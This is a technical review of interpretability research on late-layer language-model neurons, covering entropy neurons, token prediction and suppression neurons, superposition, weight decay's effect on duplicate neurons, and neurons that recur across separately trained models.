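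LayerNorm's learned bias is another possible explanation in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-1.5. LayerNorm adds this bias after dividing, so if an entropy neuron lengthens the stream, everything that depends on the context becomes smaller relative to the bias. Ablating the neuron would then favour tokens that the context supports, including copied ones, over tokens that the bias favours in every context. Repeating the ablations with the divisor held fixed would test this. The bias can't be the full explanation, because Llama doesn't have one and still had the largest shift from "neither" to the context.

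### Answers based on retrieved documents

Many applications give a model documents to answer from, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Users usually want the model to copy from these documents. Kuleshova and colleagues found that induction heads have two opposing effects on the model's confidence in this setting. They studied cases where the model correctly answered a question about a passage and its induction heads were most active. Ablating the top five induction heads raised both the loss and the entropy more than ablating random heads did, so the heads support the right answer and make the model more confident in it.

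Ablating the same heads also tended to reduce the activations of the entropy neurons in all three models tested, while ablating random heads had almost no effect. The link that Stolfo and colleagues found in exact repeats therefore also holds for more realistic answers. Those entropy neurons raise the entropy, so they partly undo the confidence that the induction heads create. This can make a correct answer copied from a document look uncertain, which is a problem for tools that treat high entropy as a sign of a made-up answer.

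Kuleshova and colleagues propose multiplying the entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are, so that uncertainty counts for less when the model is copying. They evaluate this score by its AUROC, the probability that it is higher for a randomly chosen made-up answer than for a randomly chosen well-supported one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. On one set of questions, the new score reached 0.72 for Llama-2-7B and 0.73 for Llama-2-13B, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the highest entropy in the answer.

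This improvement doesn't show that entropy neurons were causing the false alarms. The inactivity of the induction heads predicts made-up answers by itself, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73 in four settings, so combining it with the entropy could help even if the entropy neurons had no effect. A more direct test would be to ablate the entropy neurons and check whether the model's entropy then predicts made-up answers better.

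### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Recent work has found large changes in confidence in models trained to follow instructions or reason at length, but it has revealed little about these neurons. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning made every model it tested more confident, without a matching gain in accuracy. For example, Llama's accuracy on a set of science questions stayed at 82.2% while the entropy of its choices fell. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found earlier that the entropy neurons' output weights barely change during such training, but the neurons could still fire differently.

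A similar question arises for reasoning models, which developers often train by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how this training can make the output entropy collapse, so the model explores too few ways of solving a problem. Entropy neurons might become less active during training, or they might stay just as active while earlier layers produce much larger differences between the logits. Recording their activations on the same texts throughout training would distinguish these possibilities.

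*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes the confidence a model states in words, such as "I'm 90% sure", from the adjustment of token probabilities by entropy and token frequency neurons. The architecture also separates the two. Later positions can read what earlier layers computed at the answer, but no attention head reads the output of the last MLP. If a last-layer neuron lowers the model's confidence in "Paris" as the model writes it, the model can't use that adjustment when it later states how sure it is. The neuron can only act again on the tokens of the statement itself.

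Neurons in other layers may carry information about whether the model will answer correctly. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "value neurons" whose activations predict, before the model starts to answer, whether it will get a problem right. On average over four models and two benchmarks, they predicted this better than the next-token probability or the model's stated confidence. Entropy neurons could in principle respond to this information, but predicting errors and changing the output's entropy are different roles, and a model could have neurons for either one without the other.

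### Signs of error in the weakly read directions

If entropy neurons fire more when the model is likely to be wrong, the directions they write to should contain signs of upcoming errors. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of this in *HARP*. They trained a classifier to detect made-up answers from the part of the residual stream in the 5% of directions that the unembedding reads most weakly, and it reached an AUROC of 0.928 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They call these directions a "reasoning subspace" because they theorize that the model keeps its reasoning there and the unembedding filters it out.

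Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, confirm that the weakly read directions predict whether an answer is correct. They also find that this information is redundant, since a classifier that used the entire stream was barely better than one that used only the strongly read directions. The paper doesn't discuss entropy neurons. We would expect this redundancy if entropy neurons respond to signs of uncertainty elsewhere in the stream, but also if many components respond to the same signs, so the result doesn't identify entropy neurons as the source.

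Another result in the survey suggests that any hedging is incomplete. Classifiers usually predicted correctness better from the residual stream than from the token probabilities, especially for confident errors. The stream therefore contains information about those errors that the model hasn't fully used to lower its confidence. On TriviaQA, the stream's advantage was larger for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B (AUROC 0.908, against 0.884 from the probabilities) than for the base version (0.897 against 0.893). Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change how information about correctness is spread across the stream. It could also change how well the last layer turns that information into lower confidence. Ablating the entropy neurons in both versions would help test this second possibility.

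## Are these roles held by single neurons or by directions that many neurons share?

Confidence and the prediction of years each depend on more than one neuron. Stolfo and colleagues picked out six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, and GPT-2 Medium has many neurons that promote years. Each of these neurons could still be dedicated to a single role, or one neuron could have several roles, such as promoting years in some texts and colours in others. A role might also belong to a direction in the residual stream, and it might matter little which neurons write to that direction.

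### Near-copies and opposed pairs

Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many of the neurons that recurred across their models seemed to have duplicates. For example, 105 neurons fired on the marker that opens a text, and clusters of late-layer neurons affected the same tokens. This looks wasteful, since one neuron with output weights twice as large could have the same effect as two copies.

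Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron's weights with those of the most similar other neuron and found very few near-identical pairs. Recurring neurons had much closer matches than the rest, so duplication may be fairly uncommon overall. Near-copies can also behave differently. For example, neurons that respond to the same word fragment may differ in whether they respond to it as a whole word, at the start of a longer word or in the middle of one.

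Some neurons come in opposed pairs, like the entropy neuron L23.945 and the anti-entropy neuron L22.2882. Because GELU activations can't be strongly negative, a model needs at least two GELU neurons to push strongly in both directions along one line, while one gated neuron is enough. Recent models with gated neurons should therefore have fewer opposed pairs, but Gurnee and colleagues studied only GELU models, so they couldn't test this.

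### Does weight decay favour copies?

Gurnee and colleagues offer five possible explanations for the duplicates. One is that weight decay favors spreading a computation over several neurons, but a short calculation shows that it doesn't for ReLU neurons.

Suppose a model has m identical neurons, each with input weights of length a and output weights of length b. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input by a positive number multiplies its activation by the same number, so the neurons' combined strength is proportional to mab. Hold this at a fixed value c, so that the neurons always do the same job. If weight decay acts as a penalty on squared weights, their cost is:

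penalty = m(a² + b²)

Since (a − b)² can't be negative, a² + b² is at least 2ab, and the penalty is at least 2mab = 2c. It reaches this minimum when a = b = √(c/m). The minimum doesn't depend on m, as the table shows for c = 2.

| Arrangement | Input length | Output length | Combined strength | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| One neuron with doubled output weights | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
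| One neuron with both lengths adjusted | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 4 |
| Eight copies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

A single neuron with doubled output weights has a larger weight-decay penalty than two copies, but only because its input weights haven't adjusted. Training should adjust them. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) shows that in a network that minimizes loss plus weight decay, every unit of this kind has input and output weights of equal length. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) derives how two-layer ReLU networks approach this balance. Fitting the data changes both squared lengths equally, so only weight decay affects the difference between them, and it shrinks that difference.

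Once the lengths are equal, the penalty is twice the sum of each neuron's input length times its output length. *PathProx* (2022) bases a training algorithm on these products. A penalty of this form tends to switch many neurons off, which *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) calls the "secret sparsity of weight decay". The penalty is still the same for one neuron as for several identical neurons that together produce the same output. But merging two neurons that fire on the same inputs and write different vectors lowers it. If the two vectors are at right angles and each neuron's product is 1, the penalty for the pair is 4. The penalty for one neuron that writes the sum of both vectors is only 2√2, or about 2.83. So weight decay can favour one neuron with a mixed output over two neurons with pure ones.

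The tie between copies depends on ReLU's simple scaling, which other neurons lack:

- **GELU.** Replace one neuron with four copies whose input and output weights are half as long. If the original neuron's input to GELU is 4, its activation is 4.00 and the copies together match an activation of 3.91. At an input of 1, the figures are 0.84 and 0.69, and at −1 they are −0.16 and −0.31. Shorter input weights blur the threshold. If the model needs a sharp threshold, every copy needs long input weights, which makes copies more expensive than a single neuron.
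- **Biases.** The tie survives if the bias shrinks along with the input weights, whether or not weight decay applies to the bias. It breaks if the bias stays fixed. A ReLU neuron that receives 3 from its inputs and −2 from its bias has an activation of 1, but halving only the input weights silences it. This matters because the recurring neurons in GPT-2 typically have large negative biases.
- **Gated neurons.** These have a third length, g, for the gate weights. With a ReLU gate, the combined strength is magb, and the lowest penalty for a fixed strength c is 3c^(2/3) × m^(1/3). Two copies cost 26% more than one neuron, and eight copies cost twice as much. Swish behaves approximately like ReLU when the gate is wide open.

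In most current models, then, weight decay should discourage exact copies. If they have many near-copies anyway, something else must make those neurons worthwhile.

### Other explanations for near-copies

The GPT-2 replicas apply dropout to the MLP's output, after the layer has added its neurons' contributions together. When dropout removes a coordinate of that output, it removes every neuron's contribution to it, so having copies of a neuron gives no protection. Dropout could favour copies if it switched off individual neurons instead, because one copy could then stand in for another.

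Some duplicates could be leftovers from earlier in training. They are probably still useful, because weight decay would gradually shrink the weights of a useless neuron, and recurring neurons usually have large weights. Two neurons that share a function could both survive, because weight decay does not push them to merge if they use ReLU, and might push them only weakly if they use GELU.

According to Gurnee and colleagues, the remaining two explanations fit the weights best. Near-copies might respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones, or they might form an ensemble whose errors partly cancel. In the first case, their activations should differ when one of the rare features is present, while in the second, the differences should look more like noise.

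In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a group of neurons that behaves like an ensemble. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and recorded the five neurons in each layer with the largest estimated effect on the model's top token. They then grouped neurons that kept appearing together and tested the groups on new prompts by setting the neurons' activations to zero.

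One group has six neurons, in six layers between 2 and 14, and promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues first switched off every other MLP neuron in those six layers, except for four that matter on a large share of all prompts. The model's predictions barely changed. They then removed members of the group as well:

| Neurons removed from the group | Mean KL divergence from the normal prediction |
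|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 11888 (layer 14) and 3846 (layer 5) | 0.65 |
| Those two and 14182 (layer 12) | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". Neuron 11888 is the strongest single member, but the group still works without it. Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing neuron 6134 in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

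Nearly a fifth of the groups that Shilov and colleagues classified suppress particular tokens, and their neurons are mostly in the latest layers. One group consists of two neurons in layer 29 that suppress "fraction" and related tokens. Removing both neurons raised the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from 21% to 74%. This directly shows that a very small group can suppress a token, although a language model labelled the groups and some labels may be wrong. The method looks for groups, so it could easily miss a role held by a single neuron.

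### How many token sets does one neuron serve?

Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method for splitting a neuron's weight vector into parts that each favour a small set of tokens. The method, ROTATE, doesn't run the model on any text. It starts with a weight vector w and searches for a mirror image of it, v, that minimizes:

loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis of W_U v) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards high kurtosis, the others keep v close to w, and λ sets the balance between them. After each search, ROTATE hides the tokens that stand out most, so the next search finds a different set. Avrahamy and colleagues repeated this 50 times per vector for 100 random neurons in each of layers 4 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it and layers 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

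Some neurons mix several themes. The output weights of neuron 6528 in Gemma's layer 18 have one part for riding, another for parents and another for machinery. Others have one clear theme, such as neuron 496 in Llama's layer 18, which has parts for "follow", "orders" and "obedience".

To test the parts of the gate weights, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each part and write sentences that should activate the neuron. The sentences did so for 46% to 71% of parts, depending on the layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. They also gave another language model a text that strongly activated a neuron and five descriptions, one of which belonged to the matching part. It picked the right description 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts therefore explain much, but far from all, of what activates these neurons.

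They removed one part of a neuron's output weight vector and fed the rest into the start of the model, with a prompt that gets the model to put it into words. Words from the removed part became 87% to 90% less frequent. When they removed a different part, the same words became 14% to 24% more frequent on average. So the parts are largely separable, but the test doesn't measure the neuron's effect from its own layer.

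These results suggest that a typical neuron in the middle or later layers serves several token sets, but they don't show how many. Avrahamy and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at 50 because that was enough to rebuild nearly all of the weight vector, and they didn't try to estimate the number of concepts in each neuron. The parts also overlap somewhat.

There is even less reason to count the parts of a last-layer neuron, because its direct effect on a token is the sum of the parts' effects, and one part can cancel another. In a check on 20 gate vectors from Gemma, 97.1% of the parts' top tokens were outside the top 200 for the full vector. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the middle. If output weights behave the same way, a last-layer neuron would have little direct effect on many of the token sets that ROTATE finds.

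Avrahamy and colleagues also chose their neurons at random, not for high kurtosis, and included none from the last layer, so the sample provides little evidence about the clearest prediction and suppression neurons. They point out that entropy neurons are outside the method's scope because it searches only for directions that strongly affect particular tokens.

### One gated neuron can have two roles

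Neuron 9005 in Gemma's layer 18 is also mixed, but the sign of its activation separates the two groups of words it promotes. When its activation is positive, which happens in technical text about signs and comparisons, it promotes words like "negative" and "positive", along with dashes and brackets that close a line of code. When its activation is negative, which happens in phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", it promotes "wasn't", "until" and "waiting".

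Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, argue that one should treat the two signs of a gated neuron as separate features. Write g for w_gate · x and u for w_in · x. When the gate is wide open, the activation is roughly the product gu, which equals:

gu = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²

The activation is strongly positive when x lies along w_gate + w_in, and strongly negative when x lies along w_gate − w_in. If the gate and input weights are about equally long and at right angles, which is roughly what Shabalin and Piotrowski found, these two directions are also at right angles. The neuron can then respond to two unrelated things, although it must write opposite vectors for them. So a gated neuron with two roles may still be dedicated to one role when its activation is positive and to the other when it is negative.

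### Directions for confidence and first letters

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, has its own direction and activation, and training keeps most activations at zero on each token. A sparse autoencoder applied to the residual stream can find a direction without any information about which neurons write to it.

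*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* examined about 16,000 latents for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. It measured how much of each latent's input weights lies in the ten directions that the unembedding reads most weakly. Only 0.4% of the latents, about 65, scored above 0.2. Three quarters of those were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these made up 40% of the layer's frequently active latents.

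The cutoff of 0.2 is far above the about 0.07 that a random direction would typically score in this model, but it's still low. A latent at the cutoff has only 4% of its squared length in the ten directions, while the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small write almost entirely to their near-null space.

Two of these latents, 13748 and 14325, point in opposite directions, and their combined activation closely tracks the entropy of the model's output. Removing their direction from the stream lowered the entropy, but much less when the researchers held the final normalization's divisor fixed. Some other latents in the group had almost no effect on entropy and may track something else, such as attention sinks.

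The opposed pair probably represents a single quantity. Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive activations, so they need one latent for high values and another for low ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives, for an idealized case, that the best autoencoder uses one latent for a quantity that is rarely active and two opposed latents for one that is often active. The pairs disappear in autoencoders that allow negative activations. GELU neurons have a similar restriction, which may be why GPT-2's entropy neurons also come in opposed pairs.

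The same layer of Gemma has 114 latents that promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter. For each latent, at least 90 of the 100 tokens at one end of its ranking start with the same character. Of the 114, 21 are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Others are active less often and affect tokens that share a longer prefix, as these two examples show.

| Latent | Tokens it affects | Share of text on which it is active | Top 100 tokens with the same first letter | Examples |
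|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13531 | Start with M | 15% | 97% | MM, m, mm, mf, ms |
| 12114 | Start with S, usually SL | 0.6% | 95% | SL, sl, Sl, Slide |

A neuron that wrote along the broader kind of direction might not count as a prediction neuron. If it raised the logits of 4% of the vocabulary equally and didn't change the rest, its logit effect would have a kurtosis of about 23, which is above Gurnee and colleagues' cutoff but well below Gerstner and Schütze's.

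### Weighing neurons against directions

A direction can have a clear meaning even if none of the neurons that write to it do. Suppose nine neurons each add 1 along the direction for M and 1 along a different unrelated direction, with all ten directions at right angles. Half of each neuron's squared output is unrelated to M. But the nine outputs add up to 9 along the M direction and only √9 = 3 across the unrelated directions, so just a tenth of the sum's squared length is unrelated to M. An autoencoder would receive a fairly clean signal from the stream, much as if one dedicated neuron had written it.

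Telling these cases apart requires looking inside the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this with 13 transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP using a large dictionary of rarely active features. They looked for features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, such features accounted for 58% of feature activations in the 1-billion-parameter model and 83% in the 27-billion-parameter one, but they accounted for almost none in the early layers of the 4-billion-parameter model.

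The transcoder features that match single neurons are good evidence that neurons are a natural unit in late layers, though the amount of matching also depends on how one trains the transcoder. Copying neurons might be an easy way to imitate an MLP, because its output is a sum of neuron outputs, but that is equally true in the early layers, where the transcoders mostly found other features. Neuron-like features were also more reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders from different random starting points, usually more than half of the features that appeared in both matched single neurons.

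The match holds mostly for strong activations. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron-like feature fired only about a third as often as its neuron. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations, but harder when weaker activations were included. A neuron could therefore be nearly dedicated to one role when it fires strongly and mixed when it fires weakly. The model also has no dedicated neuron for "red" in layer 22. When it translated the Russian word for "red", three mixed neurons were active in that layer, and the transcoder combined neurons into a cleaner feature.

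Other results suggest that small groups are often a better unit of analysis than single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. Shilov and colleagues left the last two layers of Llama-3.1-8B out of their analysis because the influence on a prediction seemed to be spread over more neurons there, even on individual prompts. This is evidence against the last layer consisting mostly of dedicated neurons, though it could still contain a few among thousands of others.

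For prediction and suppression, a few neurons most plausibly act on the same set of tokens, and some of these neurons are nearly dedicated to that set at high activations. "Fraction" in Llama and years in GPT-2 both fit this pattern. The neurons in such a group aren't fully interchangeable, because each has its own input weights and fires in somewhat different contexts.

The case for a shared direction is stronger for confidence. Neurons that write along a near-null direction affect the final normalization only through their combined total. Baroni and colleagues found that ablating GPT-2 Medium's top three entropy neurons together changed its entropy only slightly, so none of them controls confidence alone. But GPT-2 Small's entropy neurons write almost entirely to the near-null space, so in that model the role seems to have both its own directions and its own small set of neurons.

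Gemma may be different. In Gemma 2B, a predecessor of Gemma 2 2B, the neurons that write most to the weakly read directions act mainly by changing particular logits. If Gemma 2 2B is similar, its entropy direction could carry the sum of small contributions from many neurons, with no single neuron standing out as an entropy neuron. Removing the direction can't settle this, because it removes every neuron's contribution at once.

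## Why would a direct role at the output favour a dedicated neuron?

If a model has fewer neurons than roles, we would expect most neurons to serve several roles. Yet some late neurons appear to have only one, such as raising the logits of years or adjusting confidence. This may be because sharing a neuron does more harm when the neuron acts directly on the output.

There are four arguments that a direct role at the output favours a dedicated neuron. The argument from frequent use rests on published theory, but applying that theory to last-layer neurons is an inference. The other three are inferences from how the last layer works.

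### Later layers can't correct a last-layer neuron

Suppose a model uses one last-layer neuron for two unrelated purposes, promoting years and promoting colours. In a history text where the correct next token is "1970", the model would give "1970" a probability of 0.90 and "blue" 0.01 if the neuron promoted only years. The shared neuron also adds 3 to the logit of "blue", which multiplies its probability before normalisation by e³, or about 20.1. The probabilities then add up to 0.99 + 0.01 × 20.1 = 1.19, and dividing by this total raises "blue" to 0.17 and lowers "1970" to 0.76. The loss on "1970" increases by ln 1.19, about 0.17 nats.

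In an earlier layer, the same mistake could be harmless, because a later neuron could detect that the text calls for a year and lower the logits of the colour tokens again. After the last layer, only the final normalization, the unembedding and softmax remain, and none of them can distinguish an intended change to the logits from an unintended one.

Softmax limits the damage, though. The loss increases by ln(1 + p(e³ − 1)), where p is the wrong token's original probability, so the increase is tiny for tokens that were already implausible.

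| Probability of the wrong token | After adding 3 to its logit | Increase in loss on the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

The argument therefore only counts against sharing a neuron between tokens that compete in the same contexts. Years and months would be a bad combination, since both can follow "in", but years and Korean characters could share a neuron fairly safely.

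No later layer can cancel the unwanted effects of a neuron in the last layer, but other neurons in that layer can. If one neuron promotes years and colours, and another promotes years and suppresses colours, firing both promotes only years. This takes more than one neuron per role, but the same neurons can serve other roles in other combinations.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives an example in which sharing a neuron between features leads to a lower loss than dedicating it to one, even though the neuron acts directly on the prediction. Exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82.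 If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

A second neuron makes the difference larger. With one neuron for A and another for B, the model still can't distinguish C from D, and the loss is ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. But if one neuron fires for A and B and the other for A and C, their four on-off combinations identify all four features, and the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero. Dedicated neurons would need a third neuron to do as well, so sharing is better here because neurons are scarce.

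Whether a neuron is "dedicated" also depends partly on what we count as one role. If A and B in the example both called for numbers while C and D called for words, a neuron that fired for A and B would look like a partition neuron.

Bricken and colleagues also studied a real transformer, and their results suggest that a direct role at the output isn't enough to make most neurons dedicated. The model has only one layer, so all 512 of its neurons act directly on the logits. Yet when an annotator scored a sample of neurons without knowing where they came from, the median score was 0, meaning that the annotator couldn't even guess what the neuron represented. The researchers also had a language model describe what activates each neuron and then use the description to guess which tokens the neuron promotes. It was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

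One of these neurons responds to several languages other than English, and the tokens it promotes most include Russian and Korean ones. Promoting both does little harm, because Korean characters are very unlikely in a Russian text, and under softmax, raising the logit of a very unlikely token adds little to its probability.

The model is an extreme case, since its 512 neurons have to do everything that a larger model spreads over many layers. GPT-2 Medium has eight times as many neurons in its last layer alone, and 23 earlier layers to prepare that layer's input. A direct effect on the output clearly isn't sufficient to produce dedicated neurons when a model has too few neurons, but it might still favour them when there are enough.

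### Confidence matters at every token

Superposition adds little error when features are rarely active. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress several features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were always active gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in overlapping directions.

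Two features can point in opposite directions with little interference because the networks end with a ReLU, which removes negative values, so the pair causes errors only when both features are active. If each feature is independently active on 20% of inputs, both are active on 4%. If one is always active and the other is active on 20% of inputs, both are active on 20%.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) reported a compatible result in another toy model. The best arrangement tended to keep the most important features separate, let less important ones share, and leave out the least important. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that features "requiring low error" also tend to get cleaner directions. If that's right, there would be a second reason to keep last-layer roles separate, since their errors go straight to the output.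 But the same work describes the theory as a conceptual map that doesn't apply to every layer of every model.

This argument fits entropy neurons well because a model needs an appropriate level of confidence at every token. If an entropy neuron also promoted years, every adjustment to confidence would change the odds of predicting a year, even in the middle of a word. The neurons that Katz and Belinkov found in GPT-2 Medium were indeed among the most active on nearly every prompt.

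However, frequent activity doesn't generally go with a recognisable role. Gurnee and colleagues found that the neurons that recur across the models they studied usually fire less often than others in the same layer. The neurons that fire on nearly every token are mostly in the first quarter of the model and don't tend to recur. Some of these could still have a dedicated role, but constant use evidently doesn't lead different models to develop the same neurons.

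Constant use also can't explain neurons for rare sets such as years. Importance might help explain them, because a model that gives years too low a probability has a high loss when one appears. In the toy models, though, importance only delayed sharing, and even the most important features overlapped with others when features were rare enough.

How predictions overlap might better explain the case of years. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) note that superposition works especially well for features that exclude each other. For example, the current and previous token can form only one two-word phrase at a time. Three neurons in an early layer of Pythia 1B each respond to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, but their summed activation separates "social security" almost perfectly from the other phrases tested.

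Although only one token can come next, the model often has to adjust its predictions for several kinds of token at once. After "The meeting took place in", for example, years, months and cities are all plausible, and each needs a different adjustment. The prediction roles are therefore often active together, which makes them harder to superpose in the same neurons. This extends the 2023 reasoning to predictions and would need its own test.

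The toy models of Elhage and colleagues could either underestimate or overestimate how much features share last-layer neurons. The toy models minimize squared error, whereas language models minimize cross-entropy. Bricken and colleagues argue that squared error can favour dedicated neurons in cases where cross-entropy favours shared ones, as in their example with features A to D. The toy models also mostly store features, while neurons have to compute them. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reports that for some families of tasks, computing the results provably takes more neurons than storing them. Sharing may therefore save fewer neurons in an MLP than the toy models suggest.

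### A role that always needs the same output vector

An ordinary neuron's output vector is fixed, so a single neuron can only fill a role that always needs the same vector. Raising the logits of years is such a role, at least in the last layer, because the same unembedding is applied to the vector in every text. A single neuron couldn't recall the capital of whichever country a text mentions, because it would have to promote "Paris" in one text and "Oslo" in another.

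The training updates show why this might matter. Write u_t for token t's row in the unembedding and p_t for its predicted probability. If one ignores the small change in the divisor s, a step of gradient descent on one token moves a last-layer neuron's output weights in this direction:

(n_i / s) × [u_next − (p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + …)]

The update adds the row of the token that came next and subtracts the average row of the tokens the model predicted. Suppose the neuron fires before "1970" in one text and "1854" in another. If the rows for years have a common component, the two updates add up along it. A hundred steps of length 1 move the weights by 100 if they all go in the same direction, but typically by only about 10 if their directions are unrelated.

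For a neuron in the middle of the model, the update also has a part that passes through the later layers. How those layers respond depends on the text, so two texts that should both continue with a year could push the neuron's output weights in different directions. A role at the output should therefore be easier to learn as a single vector.

This explains how one neuron can hold a role, but not why it would hold only one. A neuron that fires before both years and colours receives both kinds of update, and its output weights become a mixture of the two. Something else has to stop it from firing in both contexts. Perhaps a neuron that starts out slightly better at promoting years becomes less useful for colours as its output weights improve, until it fires only before years. Following individual neurons from the start of training could show whether this happens.

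The depth pattern only partly supports the argument. If only a direct effect on the logits mattered, prediction neurons should peak in the last layer, as suppression neurons do, but Lad and colleagues found that prediction neurons peak somewhat earlier. The argument can't explain this difference in depth, because both kinds of neuron have equally constant output vectors.

An unchanging role would also explain why entropy neurons' weights barely change when developers turn a model into an assistant. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, the weight measure generally changed by less than 1% of its average value. But further training often changes weights very little, so we would need a comparison with other neurons to show that entropy neurons are unusually stable.

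### Entropy neurons only need to add length

The case for dedication is strongest for entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues describe them as "dedicated neurons in the final layer", but mainly explain how they work, not why so few neurons do this job. Part of the answer may be that the near-null space has only about a dozen dimensions in GPT-2 Small, and that a vector in that space affects the output almost entirely through its length.

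One can see the consequence by working out how training changes what a neuron writes there. Take an RMSNorm model and suppose that the unembedding ignores the near-null space completely. The update to that part of the neuron's output weights is then proportional to:

n_i × (average logit − logit of the next token) × near-null part of the stream

The average weights each logit by the model's probability for that token. In the earlier example with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the average is 3.70. If "Paris" comes next, the difference is −0.30, so the update makes an active neuron add less length. The difference is +1.70 if "the" comes next and +3.70 if "located" does, and in both cases the update makes the neuron add more.

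If the three tokens follow 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the difference averages +0.50, and the neuron learns to lower the model's confidence. Once the logits have halved, the average is about −0.02, so almost nothing is left to correct.

This effect is more constant than the one for years. Whatever the text is about, the update lies along the stream's existing near-null part, and only its sign and size vary. If that part points in a similar direction on most texts, the updates to the neuron all lie near a single line. This could be why GPT-2 Medium's entropy and anti-entropy neurons write in almost exactly opposite directions. It would also mean that a neuron can't learn the role this way until the stream has some near-null part.

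But a model could spread the job over many neurons that already have other roles. Weight decay would favour this, because if ten neurons that fire together each wrote a tenth of the near-null vector, their extra squared weights would add up to a tenth of what one neuron would need.

Neurons for years, colours and brackets fire when those tokens are plausible, which has little to do with whether the model is overconfident. To adjust confidence at the right moments, a model needs some neurons whose input weights make them fire when there are signs of overconfidence. If such a neuron also promoted a set of tokens, it would promote them wherever the model was overconfident, even where they didn't fit the context, and no layer comes after the last one to correct the mistake.

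All four arguments therefore apply to entropy neurons, at least in models that have a true near-null space. Pythia seems to lack one, and its supposed entropy neurons mostly change particular logits, so the fourth argument doesn't apply to them.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

If models combined unrelated roles in the same neuron roughly at random, separately trained models should rarely arrive at the same neuron, since 1,000 possible roles would give 499,500 possible pairs. But if two models each dedicate a neuron to years, those neurons should fire in similar places. Finding the same neuron in separately trained models is therefore indirect evidence that it is dedicated to one role.

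Gurnee and colleagues measured how often neurons recur by recording activations on 100 million tokens in five copies of GPT-2 Medium. For each neuron in one copy, they found the best-correlated neuron in each of the other four. Even arbitrary directions can correlate somewhat, so they subtracted the best correlation they got after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer together. They then averaged the differences over the four copies and counted a neuron as recurring if the average was above 0.5.

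Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, and almost all of those in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. The researchers had selected them by when they fire, without looking at which tokens they affect. The result therefore suggests that a recognisable effect on the output and a reproducible firing pattern tend to occur together near the end of the model.

The share of recurring neurons was similar in Pythia 160M, at 1.26%, but was 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that recurring neurons might be rarer in larger models. This would be odd if roles shared neurons mainly because neurons are scarce, since larger models have more of them. But larger models may also learn more roles, or split a broad role into narrower ones that differ between training runs. Testing this would require several separately trained copies of much larger models.

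Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, examined when recurring neurons appear. They compared five copies of GPT-2 Small at three points in training. They used 5 million tokens and the same correlation cutoff, but matched one pair of models at a time.

| Training steps | Share of training completed | Neurons that recur |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25% | 4.74% |
| 200,000 | 50% | 5.56% |
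| 300,000 | 75% | 5.71% |

Stricter and looser cutoffs gave the same trend. Most of the growth must have happened in the first quarter of training, before the earliest measurement, so the study can't show whether neurons gradually specialize or start out close to their final roles.

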